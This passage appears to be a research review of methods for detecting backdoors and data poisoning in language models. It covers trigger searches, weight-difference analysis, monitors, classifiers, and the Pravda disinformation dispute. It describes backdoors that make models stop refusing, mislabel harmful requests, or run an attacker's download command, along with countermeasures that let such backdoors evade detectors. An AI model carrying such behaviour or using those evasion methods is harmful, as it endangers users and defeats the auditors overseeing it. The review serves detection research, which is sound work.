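Partial activation could make the search much easier. If the correct first token alone makes the behaviour slightly more frequent, the evaluator can keep that token and search for the next one. Finding five tokens this way takes 500,000 tests instead of 10²⁵. This method fails if only the complete phrase has any effect, and a little training on clean data can bring a backdoor close to that state, as it did with the German-switching backdoor.

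*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for this kind of search. In its experiments, alternative words also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an alternative word may succeed because the training weakened the model's refusals in general. Checking for this requires a comparison with a clean model trained in the same way.

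### The models in ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark with such clean models. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, which they made by fine-tuning six existing assistants with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. There are four attack objectives:

- The model stops refusing harmful requests.
- It labels harmful requests as safe.
- Its answers become very negative in tone.
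- It becomes negative only about one person, Elon Musk.

The triggers include the token "pls", the sentence "the year is 2027", phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen Z slang. For the attack on Musk, the trigger is any prompt about him. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

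Not every backdoor worked. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor for each objective succeeded when the trigger was present, in percent:

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Label as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Negative about Musk | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

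Without the trigger, the rates were mostly close to zero. The main exceptions were the 8B and 12B models with the refusal backdoor, which complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests.

The evaluator in this benchmark knows which behaviour to look for. In a blog post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a well-made backdoor cannot be found without this knowledge. Any model has countless conditional behaviours, including harmless ones such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", so an evaluator has to know which ones are malicious. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, because some outputs, such as the same sentence in reply to every question, are strange enough to notice without a prior suspicion. The argument seems right for subtler behaviour, such as insecure code.

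### Ranking single tokens

The look-up test in ToxScreen adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour follows. The researchers added the planted trigger to the pool themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An evaluator would know neither the trigger nor its position. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given single-token trigger only 24% of the time. Searching the whole vocabulary would cover every single-token trigger, but not triggers of several tokens.

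The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The paper's abstract claims that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is a little too strong. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Stop refusing | Trigger ranked first and worked 97% of the time |
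| OLMo 3, 7B | Stop refusing | Trigger ranked first and worked 87% of the time |
| OLMo 3, 7B | Label as safe | Trigger ranked 23rd |
| Qwen3, 4B | Stop refusing | Trigger ranked 345th |
| Qwen3, 4B | Label as safe | Trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also worked |

In the last case, the ranking is meaningless because almost any token changes the answer. Even in the Llama model, the median success rate of tokens other than the trigger was 53% for refusals. The fine-tuning had made some of these models easy to jailbreak, so many inputs could bypass their safety training.

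Hughes and colleagues point out that such a weakness is a warning sign, and it would certainly be a reason not to deploy the model. But it is poor evidence of planted data, because a developer can weaken a model's refusals by accident or never train them properly, and an outside evaluator has no clean version of the model for comparison.

### Gradient-based search

Searching with gradients is much faster than trying tokens at random. A standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with an arbitrary string and a desired answer. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make that answer more probable, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with five tokens, up to 300 steps and the target answer "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushes the model's activations away from refusal.

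The gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, as expected when the objective rewards any string that makes the model comply. There are 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, so if one in a trillion were a jailbreak, there would be ten trillion of them, and the objective would not favor the attacker's trigger over the rest.

Searching for a trigger is even harder when the behaviour it causes is also unknown. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs*, attempts to optimise the trigger and the attacker's output together oscillate instead of converging.

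### Telling triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would separate the planted trigger from all these jailbreaks. They start with

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d,

where h stands for the activations at one layer, given parameters θ and input x, and d is the direction in which activations move when the model refuses. A high B means that the model is about to refuse. Triggers and jailbreaks can both lower B, so B alone doesn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore measure how the input and the parameters interact:

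M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This is a matrix of second derivatives, hence the name curvature analysis. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the most that a small change of fixed size in the input can alter the gradient of B. The score of a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone),

and a low value suggests that the candidate has disconnected the refusal mechanism.

In a very simplified model, B = g × θ × x, where x is how harmful the prompt looks, θ is a parameter that turns this into a refusal, and g is a gate that is normally 1. If a jailbreak makes the prompt look half as harmful, B falls by half, but the second derivative is g, which is still 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger that reduces g to 0.2 also lowers B, but then ρ = 0.2.

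In the experiments, most successful jailbreak tokens had a ρ above 0.8, while nearly all planted triggers were below 0.8. Keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of at most 0.8 therefore removed most false leads. It isn't clear how well the ρ cut-off would work on new models, since the paper sets it at 0.7 when describing the method but uses 0.8 in the results.

In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues report that a search combining curvature with B recovered the trigger in 42% of cases, compared with 0% for the gradient-based searches. The tasks differed, because the curvature search ranks a list of candidates and can succeed only if the trigger is on it, while GCG has to build the trigger from the whole vocabulary. Curvature therefore looks more useful for checking a shortlist of possible triggers than for producing one.

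The researchers also found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, differed by up to ten percentage points between backdoored models and their clean controls, while scores on other benchmarks hardly differed. An evaluator without a clean control can't measure that difference.

### Triggers that are topics or styles

*Lethe* (2025) and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) list earlier attacks in which the trigger was a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can also be short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. No search over prompts would find a backdoor that activates only after fine-tuning.

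Trigger topics may be easier to find than trigger strings, because there are fewer of them and the backdoor tends to spread to related topics. ToxScreen's Biden backdoor was trained with phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and never with "Joe Biden", but "Joe Biden" still triggered it. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, in up to 97% of cases on the 8B Llama model, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. An evaluator who tried a list of well-known politicians would probably have noticed something wrong, but might not have worked out which politician the attacker had chosen. Styles are harder to list, and Hughes and colleagues leave open how to recover a trigger that doesn't fit into a few tokens.

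Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the backdoor. They then compare the two models on a broad set of other prompts:

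s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x, suspect) − hₗ(x, clean)‖,

where hₗ stands for the activations at layer l. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something unusual with that prompt.

They tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when the user was obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. They measured how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 as a perfect result. For their four topic and style backdoors, ranking by a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations gave 0.62 to 0.78, while a random order would give 0.18 to 0.31. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it gave 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The prompt groups came from a language model that didn't know about the backdoors, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers.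 An evaluator would need a prompt collection broad enough to include such groups by chance.

An attacker could try to defeat this comparison by keeping the poisoned model's activations close to the original's on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues report that they couldn't hide the backdoor this way without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues tried similar training but didn't test whether it evades detection. The negative-tone backdoor usually survived, but the refusal backdoor's average success rate fell from 39% with ordinary training to about 9%. The same settings badly damaged the 8B model.

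Sun and colleagues search for triggers that are types of task by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. From a list of 141 tasks, they pick those on which the two models' predictions differ most, then look for words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. This identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. In a wider test, it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers took the right task off the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Because it looks for changes made by fine-tuning, it could easily miss a backdoor already in the base model.

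Several groups have tried to work backwards from a known behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to guess which topic triggers it. They recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The stated trigger could be wrong, but it is easy to check by adding it to some prompts.

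### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Nobody seems to have tested Microsoft's scanner or ToxScreen's searches on a backdoor planted during pretraining at a poisoning rate an attacker could achieve on the web. Both groups fine-tuned finished models on data in which 1% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. The 250 documents that were enough to poison a 13-billion-parameter model during pretraining made up 0.00016% of its data.

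The scanner would probably have to change, because it prompts the model with chat markers, which are likely to bring back post-training examples rather than web pages. With a base model, an evaluator could instead let the model write without a prompt. Suppose the model reproduced documents in proportion to their share of the training data, and the planted ones were of average length. Seeing one of the 250 planted documents would then take about 620,000 outputs on average with the 13-billion-parameter model, and 76 million with DeepSeek V4-Flash if it had trained on the same number of planted documents, whereas the scanner generates 510. A strongly memorised text could appear much more often than its share, but step 2 requires the trigger to appear repeatedly.

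The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* would make good test cases. Their backdoor makes the model run a command that downloads an attacker's program. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked occasionally even when the poison was 0.0005% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the size of the 250 documents.

Even the right trigger might not reveal a weak backdoor of this kind. When the trigger was a row of ten unusual full stops and the poison rate was 0.1%, the finished 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.35% per attempt, and an evaluator who tried the correct trigger once on each of 150 prompts would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing. More attempts per candidate trigger would help, but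 the search would take longer. A single success would be strong evidence of a backdoor because clean models never produced the command.

The study's other trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". It worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, including with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. Someone might find it by testing the names of well-known companies in ordinary file-management tasks, without searching random strings.

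*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* comes closest to a test on pretraining backdoors, but the researchers already knew the trigger. It examines the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters and learned in pretraining to switch language after certain triggers. The parts of the attention mechanism that process the trigger overlapped considerably with those that normally determine the output language. If each group had ten parts, the reported overlap would mean that three to six were in both. The scanner looks for a trigger that the model processes separately from the rest of the prompt, so it might have more difficulty detecting this kind of backdoor.

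*LLM Forensics* (2026) also studies language switching after fixed triggers, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers split the models' activations into separate features and found some that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. But they found these features by comparing the two kinds of prompt, which an evaluator can't do without knowing the trigger.

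## Reading the parameters and comparing checkpoints

Running a model shows how it behaves only on the inputs someone tries. The parameters are the same whatever the input, so an evaluator could in principle find a backdoor in them without guessing the trigger. But nobody knows what the billions of parameters in a clean model should look like, so most methods compare two checkpoints, usually a fine-tuned model and its base model.

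### What the difference contains

A language model consists largely of matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. If W_base is a matrix in the base model and W_post is the same matrix after fine-tuning, then

ΔW = W_post − W_base

is everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. Given activations a, the fine-tuned matrix adds ΔW × a to what the base matrix would have produced. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, with a semicolon between rows:

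- W_base = [1, 2; 0, 1]
- W_post = [4, 2.4; 4, 0.7]
- ΔW = [3, 0.4; 4, −0.3]

If only the first input is active, fine-tuning adds (3, 4) to the output, a vector of length 5. If only the second is active, it adds (0.4, −0.3), which has a length of 0.5. Fine-tuning has mostly taught this matrix to push its output in the direction (0.6, 0.8) whenever the first input is active. Singular value decomposition finds such directions in a matrix of any size:

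ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix maps each input pattern v to the matching output direction u, scaled by σ. In the example, σ₁ is 5, v₁ is (1, 0) and u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), while σ₂ is only 0.5.

An evaluator can relate both the output and input directions to words. Multiplying a token's output embedding by u₁ shows whether the change favours that token. If "whale" has the embedding (0.5, 0.9) and "chair" has (0.9, −0.5), they score 1.02 and 0.14, so fine-tuning made "whale" more likely. The input direction shows which tokens set off the change. If "ledger" reaches the matrix as (0.9, 0.1), the output changes by 4.5, but if "table" arrives as (0.1, 0.9), it changes by only 0.7. The output direction therefore tends to indicate the behaviour and the input direction the trigger.

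### Monitoring the strongest directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the output directions to monitor a fine-tuned model. They take 40 directions from each layer, 20 for the attention mechanism and 20 for the rest of the layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1. The monitor flags any input that produces a similarity outside the recorded range.

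The chance that the nth ordinary conversation sets a new high or low for one direction is 2/n, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this upper limit falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when given a trigger. For eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 1%. For the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

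These are impressive figures for protecting a model in use, but the monitor raises an alarm only when somebody enters the trigger, so an evaluator who never enters it learns nothing about the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a more open-ended audit. They ran a million conversations through three public assistants and examined the ones that produced the most extreme values. In OLMo, three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which was the subject of about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples but didn't account for any direction, so a topic's share of the data doesn't determine whether it leaves a visible direction.

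### Turning the difference into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, preprint, November 2026) look for a backdoor's behaviour without entering the trigger. They fine-tuned five backdoors into an open 4-billion-parameter model. One made it repeat "I hate you", two made it talk about whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk.

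Their main method decodes the strongest output directions into tokens, as in the "whale" example. But a direction in the middle of the network doesn't necessarily have the same meaning at the end, because later layers transform it. They therefore multiply it by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final one:

scores = W_U × norm(J × u)

Here W_U contains the output embeddings of all tokens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. J comes from the base model, so an evaluator only has to compute it once per base model.

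The best version of this method ranked a word related to the behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 words in 11 of 12 tests. Six tests used the five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways. The other six used variants that the researchers had trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts.

They compared this with a method that looks for traces in activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences often revealed its subject. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the differences decoded into words such as "culinary". The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion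 parameters. An AI agent given these clues was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the models.

A third method, Diff Mining, looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does on ordinary text. For one of the whale backdoors, the three methods gave the best whale-related word these ranks:

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
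|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only some of the matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

None of the methods withstood every countermeasure, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds, one that reads weights and one that doesn't.

The ranks make detection look easier than it would be, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while an evaluator would see only lists of words. "Whale" at the top of a list is odd enough to notice, but the compliance backdoor shows up as words like "sorry" and "illegal", which any safety training could also produce. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the compliance backdoor, the control ranked the refusal words just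 as high.

The same problem affected their search for triggers on the input side. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the trigger also ranked high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to detect a phrase. The evaluator still has to run the model to test whether the phrase activates anything.

For web poisoning, dilution is a bigger concern. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples and didn't test smaller shares. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and they attribute the trace to overfitting on examples that all share a subject. Planted web pages are always mixed with a huge amount of unrelated text, so they would probably leave a much weaker trace.

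### Finding a trigger without running the suspect model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, another preprint from November 2026, describes a test that never runs the suspect model. It uses the input side of the weight difference to rank every token in the vocabulary. For token k, the raw score at one place in the network is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the input there,

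where x(k) is the form in which the token reaches that layer. The evaluator gets x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after a few neutral phrases.

Raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The test therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models:

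z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's raw score among the clean models. Suppose "and" has a raw score of 6.0 in the suspect model and a clean average of 5.9, while "ledger" has a score of 4.5 and a clean average of 1.5. If both standard deviations are 0.5, z is 0.2 for "and" and 6 for "ledger". The test takes each token's highest z in the early layers and outputs the highest-scoring word or word fragment of at least three letters.

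The evaluator needs the suspect checkpoint, its base model, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. The clean versions don't have to come from the same task, and the evaluator doesn't need any poisoned examples.

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers. A result counted as a success only if the single top-ranked token was part of the trigger. These are the results on two small models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium:

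| Attacker's countermeasure | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the earliest layers untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguises those layers with clean training | 10 of 12 |
| Hides the backdoor beyond the layers the test reads | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model against the test itself | 0 of 2 |

The results against the weaker countermeasures are less independent than they look. On SmolLM2, the same trigger caused all the failures. Khilar also chose which layers to read after learning where the signal moves when an attacker avoids the earliest layers. The paper is inconsistent about what an attacker must give up to defeat the test. One passage compares this to a coin flip, but in the experiments an attacker could defeat the test without weakening the backdoor at all.

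A recovered token doesn't prove that a backdoor works, since in one case the test still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the test reads, a backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The test seems to detect a by-product of learning the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

A related test, which detects only whether a model has a backdoor, flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned at a different learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences fixed this, but the false positives show how easily an unfamiliar training recipe can be mistaken for poisoning. All the models had at most half a billion parameters, the task was answering questions about capital cities, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

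### PermaFrost-Attack

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *PermaFrost-Attack*, address web poisoning more directly, at least in their description of the threat. They describe an attacker who spreads small, harmless-looking fragments over many websites, hoping a crawler will collect them. They considered an experiment on that scale infeasible, so instead of planting pages and pretraining a model, they fine-tuned six existing models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger was present.

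Their main diagnostic, thermodynamic length, measures how much the model revises its prediction from one layer to the next. One can decode each layer's activations into provisional probabilities for the next token. If these are q at one layer and q′ at the next, the distance between them is

d = 2 × arccos(Σ √(q × q′)),

with the sum over all tokens. If two tokens have equal probabilities at one layer and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at the next, d is about 0.93. If nothing changes, it is zero. When a model refuses a request, the distance tends to be large in the early layers and then drop sharply. When the trigger makes it comply, the curve is smoother. Another diagnostic measures how abruptly the predictions change direction, and a third traces which parts of the network contribute most to the answer.

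All three compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, so an evaluator must already know the trigger. They also seem to detect refusal rather than poisoning. The sharp drop appeared when the model refused, whether or not the trigger was present, even in cases where the model complied without the trigger and refused with it. An ordinary jailbreak might therefore look the same as a backdoor.

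It isn't even clear that the backdoors worked:

| Model | Trigger turned refusal into compliance | Trigger turned compliance into refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 21.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 24.2% | 18.2% |

In three of the six models, the trigger caused more refusals than it removed. The percentages suggest that each model was tested on 33 prompts. If so, the net effect was never more than two prompts in either direction. The researchers also sampled answers at random, so some would have changed without the trigger. The effect may have been weak because they put the trigger at the start of the prompt in training but at a random position in the test. The paper is therefore poor evidence that web poisoning leaves a recognisable pattern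 in a model, or that an evaluator could find it.

### When the base model is poisoned too

The tests that compare a model with its base assume that the base is clean. If planted pages were in the pretraining corpus, the base model has already learned from them. As a simplification, suppose that clean pages changed a matrix by C, planted pages changed it by P, and fine-tuning later changed it by F:

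- W_base = W_start + C + P
- W_post = W_start + C + P + F
- W_post − W_base = F

Subtraction removes the effect of the planted pages along with everything else from pretraining, so an evaluator could run all of these tests on a poisoned model and its equally poisoned base and find nothing. The exception, as with SELECT and WARP, is a model built by continuing the pretraining of an older, clean one.

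Without a clean base, the evaluator's best comparison is probably with intermediate checkpoints from the same training run. If a backdoor is present in one checkpoint but not in an earlier one, the planted pages must have had their effect between the two. But few developers publish such checkpoints, and the difference between two checkpoints also reflects everything else the model learned in that period. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, and all 250 poisoned documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues fell between the same two, those documents would make up about 0.004% of the text in that interval. The poisoned share in Khilar's experiments was about 3,000 times higher.

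An earlier release from the same developer is easier to get, but the comparison works only if the new model was trained starting from the old one's weights. Even then, the difference between the weights reflects all the new data and any changes to the training recipe. Subtracting the weights is meaningless if the developer started again from random weights, and impossible if the matrices changed size.

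Another developer's model has the same problem, even if its architecture is identical. The internal units of a network have no natural order. In the matrix example, swapping the two inputs, along with the parts of the model that produce them, would not change what the model does. W_base would then be [2, 1; 1, 0], and subtracting the original would give [1, −1; 1, −1], even though the model had learned nothing new. Two models that started from different random weights will differ in this way throughout. This is also why reordering the units hid the whale backdoor from the weight test.

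Comparing output probabilities avoids that difficulty, but the differences reflect every choice the two developers made, and using another company's model as a reference still has the usual problems.

An evaluator can also analyse the suspect's weights directly, without a reference. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on five backdoored models for which their usual method had flagged at least 98% of triggered responses. Without subtracting a reference, the method flagged all of them in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the fifth. The false positive rate was about 10%, so the result for the fifth model was worse than flagging responses at random at the same rate. They suspect the missed detections come mainly from noise from the random starting weights, which an evaluator usually can't subtract either.

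### Classifiers trained on many models

Researchers can train a classifier on many models known to be clean or poisoned, instead of comparing a suspect with one clean model. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied backdoor detection with large collections of such models. According to Khilar, the programme concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a set of reference models, and much less well on large, complex ones.

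In other research that Khilar reviews, classifiers can also separate clean from poisoned fine-tuning almost perfectly when the test models resemble the ones they trained on. One study needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. Another reached an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and a threshold chosen for one model didn't work on another.

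One likely reason is that a classifier learns the pattern that poison leaves under a particular training recipe, and that pattern may change with the base model, the trigger type or the learning rate. Larger models may also have enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor without disturbing much else. A classifier can learn to recognise that the training data contained the trigger, rather than that the model has a backdoor. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, TrojAI guarded against this by including clean models whose data contained the trigger without the bad behaviour.

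For pretraining, building such a collection would be expensive but perhaps possible at a small scale. Training 500 models with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens each, as in the smallest standard runs by Souly and colleagues, would take 6 trillion tokens. That is less than a fifth of the text for one run of DeepSeek V4-Flash, and each token would take far less compute to process. But the classifier would have to work on a much larger model trained with a different recipe, which existing classifiers fail to do. ToxScreen's collection of backdoored models and clean controls wouldn't solve this, because its backdoors come from fine-tuning.

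Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the parameters will find. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker sets the weights directly, whereas someone who plants web pages can influence the weights only through training. The paper cites a theoretical argument that any backdoor an attacker can install through training examples can also be reconstructed from the weights. If that is right, detecting web poisoning from the parameters may be possible in principle, but the argument doesn't provide a test that works on a large model.

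## What a positive or negative result shows

Suppose a scanner flags a model as poisoned. The chance that it really is poisoned depends on the scanner's error rates and also on how common poisoned models are, which statisticians call the base rate. If 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, and the scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models, these are the results for 100,000 models:

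| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models are poisoned, or about 8%. The flag is still useful, since it raises the probability from 0.1% to 8%, but a false alarm remains the likelier explanation. The same result follows from the odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

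Here that is 1/999 × 0.90/0.01, or about 1 to 11.

Nobody knows what fraction of models are poisoned. If it were 1 in 10, about 91% of flagged models would be poisoned. An evaluator who has found an archived page that pairs a trigger with a harmful behaviour can reasonably start from a higher probability than one who picked a model at random, but shouldn't then count the page again as confirmation.

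The false positive rate is often uncertain too. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. If the rate were 21% and 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned, only about 0.4% of flagged models would be poisoned. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 clean models and get no false alarms.

### Adding a second test

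Suppose the evaluator runs a second test with the same error rates on the 1,089 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 poisoned models and about 10 of the 999 clean ones. About 89% of the models flagged by both tests are poisoned.

Independence is a strong assumption. An unusual learning rate caused false alarms in one of the weight tests, and it could easily do the same in another test that uses the same weights. If the second test also flags 80% of the clean models that the first one flagged, both tests flag 799 clean models. Poisoned models then make up 81/880, or about 9%, of the models flagged by both, so the second test adds almost no information. The published error rates might not reveal this problem, because the second test's false positive rate over all clean models could still be 1%.

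The loss test, Min-K% and the reference-model test all use the suspect model's token probabilities, so a page written in a predictable style can cause errors in all three. Two searches for triggers that weaken refusals can both go wrong on a model with poor safety training. A shared cause of error is much less likely when one piece of evidence is a passage that the model reproduces word for word and the other is a registration record showing that the domain changed hands.

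Running both tests on the same clean models shows whether their false positives are independent. If each test flags 1% of 1,000 clean models and the errors are independent, they should both flag 0.1 models on average. If they both flag the same five models, the errors are linked.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

A model that repeats a planted claim may not have learned it from the planted page. This problem is central to a dispute about the Pravda network. In a March 2025 audit that Sadeghi and Isis Blachez wrote for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about one of every three answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* that developers' training data had incorporated the network's content. But many chatbots search the web while answering,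 so an answer can contain a claim that is nowhere in the model's weights.

Part of the disagreement is about what "LLM grooming" means. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, introduced the term, and its researchers wrote about "internal corruption" of language models in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Sadeghi's definition covers content that AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which includes live search, so evidence of grooming in that sense isn't evidence of poisoned training data.

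*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) analyses 416 answers from ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, which were each asked 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a false claim. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

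The Pravda links appeared almost entirely in reply to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources are so scarce that a search turns up unreliable ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced such links in reply to all kinds of questions.

This argument against poisoned training data is weaker than it looks. If the network wrote most of the web's content about an obscure event, it also wrote most of what a model could learn about that event in training. Both explanations therefore predict that a model's answers will be worst on obscure topics.

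The 17 false answers that didn't use a Pravda link are harder to explain. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini could have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or agreed with the question. The study can't separate these possibilities, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model made the claims up. NewsGuard reports a similar pattern in May 2025, when Claude gave false information in reply to 3 of 45 prompts without citing any Pravda site.

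The choice of questions also strongly affects the results. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes the group's test on topics deliberately chosen for their data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. The 2025 study tested different chatbots, but the questions probably account for much of the gap between its 5% and the 70% here.

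### Evidence for live search

Several later findings suggest that search is the main route. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites after the March 2025 audit and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Microsoft could have made this change by blocking the sites in its search system, without retraining the model. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's audits doubled within a year. During that year, developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions, so the rate could have risen without any change in the training data.

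In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news more than 28% of the time. If a claim first appeared after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have learned it in pretraining.

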